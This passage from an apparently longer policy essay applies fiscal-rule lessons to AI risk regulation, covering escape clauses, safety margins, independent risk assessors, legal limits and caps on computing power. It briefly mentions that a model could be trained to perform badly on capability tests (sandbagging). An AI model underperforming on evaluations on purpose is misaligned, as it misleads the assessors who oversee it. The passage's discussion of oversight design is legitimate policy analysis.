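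GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

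Any binding limit creates a similar incentive to misreport, as Greece did with its deficit figures. The usual fiscal remedy is to have someone else check the figures. Anthropic has partly done this by introducing published risk reports and outside review, but the reviewers do not decide whether development continues.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. A company hardly needs a policy to have that freedom, and the public cannot rely on the company to use it.

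Conditional promises could still help if enough developers made them and could verify one another's conduct. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all sides could let developers reduce risk step by step, each responding to the others' restraint. It warns that if any one company defected, everyone could return to racing. No developer will stop if each waits for proof that the others have already stopped.

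### Relaxing the limit if China speeds up

The AI Futures Project would set the US risk limit at a level the country could achieve on its own while staying ahead of China. The government could relax the limit if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar regulation. The project does not specify how much acceleration would justify relaxing the limit or how far the limit could rise.

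The strongest argument for an escape clause is the case of a foreign competitor. If a careless rival is in the same country, the regulator can make it obey the limit instead of loosening the limit for everyone else, but an American regulator cannot make a Chinese company obey.

Even here, the project gives reasons to use such a clause sparingly. It estimates the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. So when American companies slow down, their Chinese rivals slow down too. The project also thinks poor security could let China obtain superhuman AI soon after American companies build it. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead.

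The same copying makes speeding up less useful. Suppose a looser limit lets American companies make three extra months of progress, and Chinese companies copy two thirds of it. The American lead grows by one month, but Americans take on the risk of all three months, and Chinese companies add risk of their own. A net-risk test would have to count the added risk from both countries' companies.

An escape clause triggered by a shrinking American lead over China would tend to loosen the risk limit at the worst time. China would probably come close to overtaking the United States late in a slowdown, when American companies had used up most of their lead. But the AI Futures Project argues that going slowly matters most late in the transition to superhuman AI, because the dangers are greater then and capable models can do more useful safety research. The clause would also add a deadline to the risk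 limit, and Gan found that no policy can satisfy both if safety research progresses too slowly.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general escape clause, 2020 to 2023 | Severe downturn across the EU or euro area | European Commission and finance ministers | No fixed date | None in figures |
| OpenAI | Competitor with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | None | More protective than the competitor |
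| Anthropic | No confidence that others follow the recommendations | Anthropic | None | The company's own plans |
| AI Futures Project | China accelerates | US government | Not specified | Not specified |

### What a defensible clause would need

The EU could tolerate a loosely designed escape clause because its members can repay the extra debt. An exception to a risk budget has to be right from the start, so it needs stricter conditions.

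The developer should have to pass a net-risk test for each exception. It would have to name the danger that the extra risk is meant to reduce, estimate both the added risk and the reduction, and allow for rivals' responses. Because estimates of AI risk differ so widely, the reduction should exceed the added risk by a clear margin. A regulator could require the expected reduction to be at least twice the added risk. The favourable example above would fail, because its reduction of 4 points is only 1.25 times its added risk of 3.2.

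Someone who does not benefit from the exception should decide whether to grant it. That rules out the developer, and it may also rule out the government when the rival is a foreign country, because the government has its own reasons to want the lead. Independent risk assessors with access to every domestic developer could judge the danger from those developers reasonably well, but they would know much less about developers abroad. They should treat that uncertainty as a reason to refuse the exception, since otherwise a vague fear of a rival would always be enough to justify it.

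The clause also needs an upper limit that does not depend on what competitors do. One way to set it is to hold back part of the risk budget as a reserve. Suppose the public accepts a cumulative risk of 10 percent over a year from three companies. If each company normally runs a risk of 0.25 percent a month, the total for the year is 8.6 percent. The remainder could cover six company-months at 0.5 percent, such as one company for half a year or all three for two months. Once companies have used the reserve, they get no further exceptions that year, whatever a rival does.

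Each exception should end automatically on a fixed date, so that a new emergency would require a new decision. The EU instead suspended its fiscal rules because of the pandemic and then prolonged the suspension because of the war in Ukraine.

#### A clause that only tightens

A regulator could also reverse the usual purpose of an escape clause, so that an emergency lowers the permitted risk. A serious incident, a failure of monitoring or an unexpectedly capable model would trigger a stricter limit. If three companies each cut their risk from 1 percent to 0.25 percent a month for six months, their cumulative risk would fall from 16.5 to 4.4 percent.

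Developers already have parts of such a clause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve safety policies. As of December 2025, eight included conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. That count includes Anthropic's policy before it changed in February 2026. OpenAI has also treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company could not rule that out, so doubt alone can lead to stricter safeguards.

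OpenAI tightened its practice after the Hugging Face attack by pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI made these decisions itself, whereas a tightening clause would oblige every developer to act when the trigger occurred.

The AI Futures Project proposes a pause that a government could impose with little preparation. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training new ones. The pause is meant to last only until the government has measures in place that allow training to resume. One weakness is that companies could still make their models more efficient and prepare training data for later.

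Tightening can be a mistake too. Delay leads to deaths if it holds up useful technology, a pause leaves existing models in use, and a rival abroad may catch up. Developers would also have a motive to hide whatever triggers the stricter limit, the same problem GovAI describes in Anthropic's old policy. The trigger should therefore depend as far as possible on things that inspectors can observe for themselves, such as whether monitoring was running.

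But a regulator can usually lift an unnecessary restriction, whereas nobody can undo a risk already taken. In the example of the careless rival, the exception lowers total risk by 0.8 points if the rival does not respond and raises it by 4 points if the rival speeds up too. It increases risk on average if the chance of that response is more than one in six, and in a race between well-funded companies the chance is probably higher. An emergency clause that can only tighten the limit is therefore the safer default. Legislators could still change the rule itself if stronger evidence for a higher limit emerged.

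## Which fiscal lessons still transfer

A regulator has reason to copy fiscal rules only if the rules improve public finances. Governments exceed their limits nearly half the time, but a limit they often break is still useful if they would have borrowed more without it.

### Whether fiscal rules reduce deficits

Potrafke (2023), in *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, reviews the research and concludes that rules reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs. A German advocacy group funded by employers supported the survey, but Potrafke acknowledges the main weakness of the evidence, which is that thrifty countries are more likely to adopt a rule, as in the research on borrowing costs. Governments may also adopt rules because their deficits are large, or wait until deficits are small and the rule is easy to keep.

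Caselli and Reynaud, whose study is included in the survey, try to get around this with data from 142 countries between 1985 and 2015. They use the presence of fiscal rules in neighbouring countries to predict whether a country has one, on the assumption that governments imitate their neighbours, whose rules should have no other effect on their deficits. In a simple comparison, countries with any fiscal rule had smaller deficits. After the correction, just having a rule made no statistically significant difference, but its design still did. Deficits were about 0.7 percent of GDP smaller in countries with well-designed rules than in countries with badly designed ones.

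*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) pooled 30 studies and reached a similarly cautious result. Most of the studies suggest that rules restrain budgets. But the results are biased when researchers ignore why countries adopt rules, and studies that find an effect appear more likely to be published. Once both biases are taken into account, the estimates are too imprecise to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

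The most convincing evidence comes from rules that somebody else imposed. Italy's central government set fiscal limits for municipalities in 1999, then relaxed them in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Potrafke describes a study by Grembi and colleagues that compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold, before and after the change. Deficits rose by around 30 percent over four years in the municipalities with relaxed limits.

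AI developers under a legal risk cap would be in much the same position as Italian towns under fiscal rules, because someone else would write and enforce the limit. A well-designed limit imposed from outside probably restrains the people it covers, but Italian officials could add up what a town had borrowed, and AI risk is harder to measure.

### Sorting the lessons

A fiscal practice is a poor model for a risk budget if it works only because a government can repay its debt, because it survives a breach, or because lenders put pressure on it. Applying that test to the main lessons of fiscal policy gives the following result:

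| Lesson | What it depends on | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safety margin below the limit | None of the three | Yes |
| Get estimates from an independent body | None of the three | Yes |
| Put the limit in law | None of the three | Yes |
| Fix corrective steps in advance | Repayment, if the steps follow a breach | Yes, if they come before the limit |
| Average over good and bad years | Repayment | Mostly not |
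| Be lenient about a first breach | Surviving it | Not for permanent losses |
| Leave enforcement to markets | A lender | No |

Averaging lets a government run a deficit in a recession and make up for it in a boom. A developer that takes extra risk first can only promise to take less later. It could instead take less risk first and save part of its allowance. A risk of 0.5 percent a year for five years and 1.5 percent for the next five adds up to 9.6 percent, the same as 1 percent a year throughout. But the amount saved is only an estimate, and if assessors underestimated the early risk, the developer would later be using an allowance that it had already used up.

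Leniency makes sense when the first breach is a warning. The EU can overlook a single year's deficit of 3.5 percent because a later budget can correct it. If a regulator excused one month at a 5 percent risk of permanent catastrophe for each of three developers, the cumulative risk from those three months would be 14 percent. Shareholders and lenders lose no more from human extinction than from an ordinary bankruptcy, so market pressure doesn't reflect the additional harm.

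### A safety margin for wrong estimates

A safety margin is the gap between the limit a government or company works to and the level it must not exceed. Eyraud, Baum and colleagues (2017), in *How to calibrate fiscal rules*, a guide from the IMF, explain how to calculate one for public debt:

1. Choose the debt limit, the level beyond which debt may get out of control. For advanced economies the IMF has used a benchmark of 85 percent of GDP, and for emerging economies 70 percent.
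2. Use past data to estimate how growth, interest rates and exchange rates vary together. Then simulate many possible futures with random shocks, including the government's likely response to rising debt.
3. Lower the starting debt until only a small share of the simulated paths, typically 10 percent, cross the limit within about six years. That starting level becomes the ceiling in the fiscal rule.

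Suppose shocks change a country's debt over six years by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percent of GDP. If the changes follow a bell curve, debt has a 10 percent chance of rising by more than 15 points. A country that accepts a 10 percent chance of crossing a debt limit of 85 percent should then set its ceiling at about 70 percent. If it accepts only a 1 percent chance, the ceiling should be about 57 percent.

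The margin has to be wider if the economy is more volatile, if the government reacts weakly to rising debt, or if the plan covers a longer period. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning, but would also need a margin for measurement error. A finance ministry knows roughly how much the government currently owes, whereas an assessor could be badly wrong about the risk a developer is currently running.

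#### From 1 percent to 0.2 percent

Suppose the public will tolerate a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe from one developer, and estimates may be five times too low. An estimate of 0.2 percent could then mean a true risk of 1 percent, so the developer has to keep its estimated risk at or below 0.2 percent. If the 1 percent has to cover three developers, each gets a cap of about 0.07 percent.

The figure of five is a judgment, but not an arbitrary one. In the earlier comparison of forecasts, the highest estimate was about five times the middle one. A regulator could treat five as the IMF treats a bad run of shocks and accept a 10 percent chance that the error is larger. If errors are equally likely in both directions and follow a bell curve when expressed as ratios, greater confidence requires a much lower cap:

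| Accepted chance that the true risk is above 1% | Error the margin has to cover | Cap on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times too low | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8 times too low | 0.13% |
| 1% | 19 times too low | 0.05% |

Because so little is known about the errors in risk estimates, the 0.2 percent cap is a better choice than a higher cap based on average risk. Estimates are often too high as well as too low, and under the same assumptions, a developer at the 0.2 percent cap would run an average true risk of only 0.44 percent. A regulator who cared only about the average could therefore allow an estimated risk of about 0.45 percent. But the average depends heavily on rare, very large errors. If one estimate in ten were more than ten times too low, the average true risk under the 0.2 percent cap would rise to 1 percent.

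Eyraud and colleagues warn that their simulations may miss extreme events and cannot anticipate structural changes in the economy. Other IMF economists, Akanbi, Gbohoui and Lam (2023), have since extended the method to natural disasters in *Calibrating Fiscal Rules*. Unlike economists studying natural disasters, an AI regulator would have no historical record of catastrophes from which to simulate shocks. It should therefore publish its chosen error factor so that others can challenge it.

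A developer's risk can also grow between assessments. If it might double before the next one, the cap has to fall by half, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. More frequent assessments would allow a smaller margin.

#### Which number to enforce

*Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability?* (López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou, 2024) reviews research showing that governments tend to move towards whatever limit applies to them, which some economists call a magnet effect. The regulator therefore has to enforce the 0.2 percent cap. If developers could exceed it without consequences as long as they stayed below 1 percent, they would probably treat 1 percent as the real limit and use up the margin between the two.

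Eyraud and colleagues recommend reviewing fiscal limits regularly but not too often, because a limit that changes every year hardly constrains anyone. The IMF counts a numerical target as a rule only if it binds for at least three years. Three years may be too long for AI, since full-speed development takes 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example. A regulator could commit to the 1 percent tolerance for several years but review the error factor whenever developers reach a new level of capability.

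### Estimates that the developer doesn't control

An optimistic forecast can cause an unintended deficit. SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* explains that governments plan spending around expected revenue and rarely make cuts straight away when growth disappoints. Every EU member except Poland has a fiscal council that prepares economic forecasts or checks the government's own.

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compared EU governments' forecasts with later figures. Forecasts of the primary balance were about 0.7 percent of GDP less optimistic where a council was active. The difference remained after adjusting for country, year, debt and the strength of fiscal rules, but it was only marginally significant, and only for councils that had been active two years earlier. Councils also seemed to make the forecasts more accurate. The typical error was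 smaller by about 1 percent of GDP, which is two-thirds of the average error, but this estimate is also imprecise.

Councils had much less effect on forecasts of economic growth. Beetsma and colleagues suggest this is because many other organisations forecast growth, so a government that strays far from them attracts attention. A government has much more private information about its own budget, and a council can challenge that advantage. AI developers also know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, so independent estimates could be especially valuable there.

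#### When governments ignore their councils

Fiscal councils can warn a government but usually can't stop it. *What should fiscal councils do?* (Calmfors and Wren-Lewis, 2011) found that none of the councils it examined had formal control over fiscal decisions. Some governments now have to follow their council's view or explain publicly why they disagree, but Beetsma and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

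Hungary founded a fiscal council in 2009. After the council criticised the next government's plans, that government cut almost all of its funding. In 2022, the British government announced tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its own council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, and the cuts set off a bond sell-off.

When a government ignores its fiscal council, lenders can react and voters can remove it. A developer that ignored its risk assessors would face neither check, so AI risk assessors need more power than fiscal councils have. Their estimates should legally determine whether a developer may continue.

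Giving unelected experts veto power is easier to defend for AI risk than for public finance. A fiscal council that could veto a budget would be choosing between schools and tax cuts, which is a job for politicians. Risk assessors would decide only whether a developer is above a limit that elected legislators had already set.

#### The AI counterparts so far

Evaluators of AI developers already have some of the access that fiscal councils have, but little of their legal protection. METR has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, according to the AI Futures Project. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no legal power to demand access when it was founded in 2023.

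The AI Futures Project describes several stronger arrangements. The government could certify private auditors, much as it approves the bodies that accredit colleges. Auditors could work inside the company instead of just receiving an employee's laptop. A government agency could compel audits, although creating the agency may require an act of Congress.

| Evaluator | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
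| Fiscal council | Guaranteed by law in many countries | Can sometimes require the government to explain itself |
| METR | By agreement with each developer | None |
| Certified private auditors (proposed) | Employee-level or embedded | Depends on the law that certifies them |
| Government audit agency (proposed) | Compulsory | Could force a developer to accept an audit |

Giving assessors access is easier than keeping them independent. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to accept that their systems are safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Developers shouldn't be able to choose their assessors or set their pay. Suppose five assessors put a developer's yearly risk at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2 percent, for an average of 0.62 percent. If the developer can replace the most pessimistic assessor with one whose estimate matches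 the average of the other four, the overall average falls to about 0.28 percent, even though the developer's conduct hasn't changed.

The assessors' mandate also matters. VoxEU describes an index that helps distinguish genuine fiscal councils from smokescreens, partly by whether their mandate covers the main things a government could hide. For AI, a mandate limited to released products would miss the models a developer uses only internally, and those may be its most dangerous.

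### Putting the limit in law

A government can base a fiscal rule on anything from an agreement between coalition parties to the constitution. Iara and Wolff found that, of all a rule's features, this legal base mattered most for how much interest a government paid. Correction and enforcement mechanisms were also very important, and the choice of monitoring body was somewhat less important.

These findings need to be applied with care because they measure how lenders react, and a risk budget has no lenders. The case for a firm legal base would be stronger if that base also changed what governments do. Potrafke reports evidence that it does from Asatryan and colleagues, who studied 132 countries between 1945 and 2015. Public debt was lower by around 11 percent of GDP in countries with a balanced-budget rule in their constitution. They estimate that Switzerland, which added such a rule in 2003,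 ended up with debt lower by about 30 percent of GDP than it would have had without the rule. But the Swiss adopted the rule because they wanted to reduce their debt, so some of that reduction might have happened anyway.

López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou reach a less favourable conclusion for the 27 EU countries between 1995 and 2022. Countries that complied with the EU's deficit limit improved their budgets, but those that also had a constitutional rule did no better than those without one. A stronger legal base, independent monitoring and clearer penalties did not seem necessary either.

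This is a real but limited challenge to Iara and Wolff. Only four countries in the sample added a rule to their constitution during the period. All 27 countries also had treaty obligations as EU members, so the study compares stronger law with weaker law. It can't show how well governments would have behaved under a voluntary promise.

AI developers' current limits are mostly voluntary promises that the developers can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The fiscal evidence doesn't settle whether a risk budget belongs in a constitution or an ordinary statute. But even an ordinary statute would stop developers from changing their own limits, and it could give assessors access and penalize breaches.

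In a theoretical model by Halac and Yared that Potrafke summarises, governments break a fiscal rule when they face large, unlikely shocks and the penalties are weak. For an AI developer, the equivalent shock might be a sudden chance to overtake a competitor. A fine that deters small breaches might seem trivial then, so the law should also let a regulator stop the work directly.

### Stopping before the limit

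Until 2017, Slovakia's debt rule required corrective measures when public debt exceeded 53 percent of GDP and spending cuts when it exceeded 55 percent. The thresholds have fallen by one percentage point a year since then. Even the original thresholds were below the EU's reference value of 60 percent, so the government had to act before its debt reached that level. A risk budget could copy this arrangement, as long as the required steps prevent new risk instead of promising to offset old risk.

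How early a developer should start halting its work depends on how quickly it can stop. Suppose the yearly risk could grow by 10 percent a week and the developer needs four weeks to notice the problem and halt its work. The risk could grow by a factor of 1.1^4, or 1.46, in that time. To stay below a cap of 0.2 percent, the developer would have to start stopping at about 0.14 percent. If it needed only one week, it could wait until about 0.18 percent.

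A simple set of steps might look like this:

| Estimated yearly risk | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | Accept weekly assessments |
| 0.14% | Stop training more capable models |
| 0.20% | Withdraw the models responsible, including from internal use |

These thresholds suit state hazard, which builds up while a model is in use. They work less well for step hazard, because a single training run could use up the whole allowance before anyone can react. Assessors would therefore have to approve each large run beforehand. If a developer had used 0.12 percentage points of this year's 0.2, and assessors estimated that its next run would add 0.1, the developer would have to make the run safer or wait until the following year.

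When IMF economists don't know how much debt a country can bear, they work backwards from what its government can do. Eyraud and colleagues start from the largest primary surplus the government could sustain, which might be 4 percent of GDP for an advanced economy. They then lower the starting debt until the government could stabilise it in nearly all simulated futures without exceeding that surplus.

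An AI regulator could likewise ask what a developer can shut down, and how fast, before deciding how much risk to allow. The AI Futures Project suggests naming a person in each company who has the authority to withdraw internal models. A regulator could use unannounced drills to test how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. A developer that took two weeks would get a lower risk cap than one that took an hour.

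Fixing the steps in advance also avoids an argument about them at the worst time, when a developer has just approached its limit and is likely to have an impressive new model and an optimistic explanation. If the law already specifies what happens at 0.14 percent, the developer can still dispute the estimate but can't negotiate the consequences.

### Are limits on computing power or capability better?

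Critics of a risk budget can point out that people manipulate limits on things they can't measure, and fiscal history supports this. Beetsma and colleagues found that governments with stronger fiscal rules published more optimistic budget forecasts, probably to make it look as if they would comply. The statistical evidence for this was much stronger than the evidence that having a fiscal council helps. In 2022 Germany wanted to spend more on its armed forces than its constitutional debt rule allowed, so it set up a special fund outside the normal budget. Developers could manipulate a risk budget much more than governments manipulate fiscal rules, because probabilities are harder to measure than money.

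One alternative is to limit how developers use their computing power. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company must use at least 70 percent of it to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. Auditors inside the company could check these percentages. A violation would be fairly clear, and a hostile government would find it harder to single out one company.

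Developers could still cheat. A company might pay a customer to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, so the project would ban such purchases. Because safety research is hard to tell from research that makes models more capable, the project would also make companies publish nearly everything they produce with their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to improve its models would then be helping its competitors at its own expense.

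Another option is to limit the capability of the models that developers use for AI research, for instance by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when progress was fastest. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, but a model's age is easy to check.

General capability limits are harder to check than they seem. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's upper cybersecurity thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model is expected to add. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks.

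For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit based on the pace of progress. Regulators would measure the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This avoids estimating a probability, but a model that fits the trend could still be dangerous.

All these substitutes still depend on a risk estimate. Someone has to decide that 70 percent is the right share for customers, or that nine months is long enough, and the only good reason for either number is that it keeps the danger acceptable. The public may never see the estimate behind a limit on computing power. Such a limit also treats a careful company and a reckless one alike if they use the same amount of computing power.

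Fiscal policy suggests using both kinds of limit. Governments can't control their debt directly, because it also depends on growth and interest rates. So more than 80 percent of countries with a debt ceiling also limit the budget balance, which governments control more closely. Eyraud and colleagues recommend setting the debt ceiling first and deriving the other limits from it.

A regulator could treat the risk budget like a debt ceiling and derive limits on computing power from it. Suppose assessors estimate that a company spending 5 percent of its computing power on capability research runs a yearly risk of 0.25 percent. If the risk is proportional to that share, the company has to reduce the share to 4 percent to meet a cap of 0.2 percent. If the company later persuaded the assessors that its risk was half as high, the limit on computing power would still apply until the regulator publicly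 changed it.

The objection is right that simpler limits should come first. The AI Futures Project recommends this order and warns that a badly run system of risk assessment could crowd out limits that are harder to manipulate. Until assessors have shown that they can withstand pressure from developers, limits on computing power should be the main constraint. Risk estimates can meanwhile show whether those limits are strict enough.

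### Will a strict limit last?

The other serious objection is that politicians will abandon a limit that nobody can meet. In the United States, Congress adopted budget rules in 1990 that helped improve public finances considerably. According to *Fiscal Risks, Fiscal Sustainability and Rethinking Fiscal Rules*, a paper for the OECD (Minarik, 2024), Congress began waiving the rules repeatedly in 2001 and let them expire at the end of 2002. Minarik adds that the public doesn't understand complex budget rules and has become cynical about politicians who ignore them. Politicians are then reluctant to ask for sacrifices for a system that people don't trust.

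An ignored rule may be worse than no rule. Potrafke describes a model by Dovis and Kirpalani in which local governments are unsure whether the central government will enforce its limits. If they already doubt that it will, introducing a rule can increase their debt, because they find out sooner that they can break it without penalty. Similarly, the first waiver of a risk budget could teach AI developers that they can exceed it.

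Governments sometimes abandon fiscal rules that they could have kept. The American rules had worked for years before Congress dropped them. A strict rule can also have some effect even when governments miss it. In research that López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou cite, governments that broke a fiscal rule tended to move back towards its limit afterwards. Similarly, an AI developer that aims for a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe and reaches 0.6 percent is still safer than one that aims for 1 percent and reaches 3 percent.

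The objection still has force against the 0.2 percent cap, which is about 60 times stricter than the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month. Even that example may be hard to achieve, so a developer might be able to comply with the cap only by stopping.

Governments often phase in fiscal limits to make them bearable, but phasing in a risk limit would allow the most risk at the start, and nobody could later undo that risk. It would be better to adopt the strict limit before the danger becomes large, while developers can meet it without much sacrifice. They would then have time to build monitoring and practise shutdowns before the limit constrained them. They would also have less reason to oppose it, just as governments sometimes adopt fiscal rules when their deficits are already small.

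If the limit proves too strict, legislators should raise the level of risk they tolerate and keep the safety margin the same. Reducing the margin would increase the real danger while the official numbers looked unchanged. If legislators accept a 5 percent risk a year, for example, an error factor of five gives a cap of 1 percent, and voters can see how much risk their government has accepted.
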